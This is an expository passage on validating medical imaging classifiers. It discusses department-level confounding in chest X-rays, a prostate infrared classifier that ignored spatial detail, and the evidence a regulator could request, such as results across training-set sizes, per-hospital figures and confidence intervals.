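Treating a hospital as a single data source can be too coarse, because its departments can differ. Zech and colleagues trained a network that distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. A classifier trained on data from that hospital alone could therefore learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

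An "external" test set may likewise come from the same hospital as the training set. Kemenes, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancement and independent validation of a deep learning-based tool for automated scoring*, trained a network to grade nail psoriasis on patients from a university hospital's rheumatology department and tested it on patients from the same hospital's dermatology department. AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The new photographs had no standard lighting or background, and the new group had no healthy volunteers or patients with other diseases, so any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

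### A classifier that ignored spatial detail

A sweep that measures only accuracy can also miss what a network has failed to learn. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues imaged the same prostate tissue with an infrared microscope, which measures the tissue's chemistry in ten bands, and with an ordinary microscope after staining. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set of images to detect tumour. On patients left out of training, accuracy was 76.4% for the infrared images and 83.9% for the stained ones.

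An accuracy of 76.4% is only about 7 percentage points higher than a classifier would score by always answering "no tumour", because 69% of the image tiles contained no tumour. Without the second network for comparison, 76.4% might have seemed acceptable.

To find out which features the networks used, Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail by replacing each tile with its average colour or infrared spectrum, then retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on the stained tissue but by less than half a point on the infrared images, so the infrared network had gained almost nothing from the shapes and textures in the tissue.

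The infrared images did contain enough information for a better classifier. The researchers trained another network to convert them into artificial stained images, and a classifier trained on those reached 83.2% accuracy. They suggest that the original network learned little about shape because the infrared spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles. The spectrum also helps on new patients, so it is not a pure shortcut, which may be why general methods for reducing shortcut use raised accuracy to 80.4% at most.

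The failure would matter most for small tumours, whose signal almost disappears when a network effectively averages over the whole tile. The infrared network did much worse than the stained-tissue network on tiles with little tumour. A hospital that sees more small tumours could therefore get lower accuracy than the overall figure, although Oh and colleagues did not test at another hospital.

The researchers did not vary the training-set size, which they name as a factor that might change the outcome. Their 9,639 tiles came from only 14 patients, so each training set included about ten patients. The labels may also have favoured the stained images, because the experts had used those images to mark the tumours. A sweep that trained on both the original and the averaged tiles at each size could test whether more patients would help. If the accuracy curves separate as the number of patients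 grows, the network has begun to use spatial detail.

### What could a developer or regulator ask for?

Suleman and colleagues recommend mandatory external validation on varied groups of patients. That would reveal a poor final model, but a single external test can't show what would happen if a developer later retrained the model on fewer patients. For that, a regulator could ask for:

- internal and external AUC at the same training-set sizes, from the same trained models;
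- the number of images, patients and hospitals at each size, and the number of positive cases in each test set;
- separate results for each hospital, since pooling can produce figures like the 0.931 for pneumonia;
- sensitivity and specificity at a threshold chosen on internal data.

A developer can make a model look better by choosing a new threshold for each hospital. Zech and colleagues set their thresholds to reach 95% sensitivity on every test set. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it requires labelled cases from the new hospital.

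Each result also needs a confidence interval that reflects the choice of both test patients and training subset. The model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC 0.046 lower at Indiana than internally. Combining the two published intervals puts the drop between roughly −0.04 and 0.13, so the model might have lost nothing or a great deal. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from Indiana having only 39 pneumonia cases. The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so narrowing the external margin from ±0.08 to ±0.03 would require nearly 300 cases.

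A sweep may need fewer cases to show that the gap changes with training-set size. Every model scores the same patients, so an unusually easy or difficult group affects all the points on a curve in a similar way, and much of that error cancels in a comparison between two sizes.
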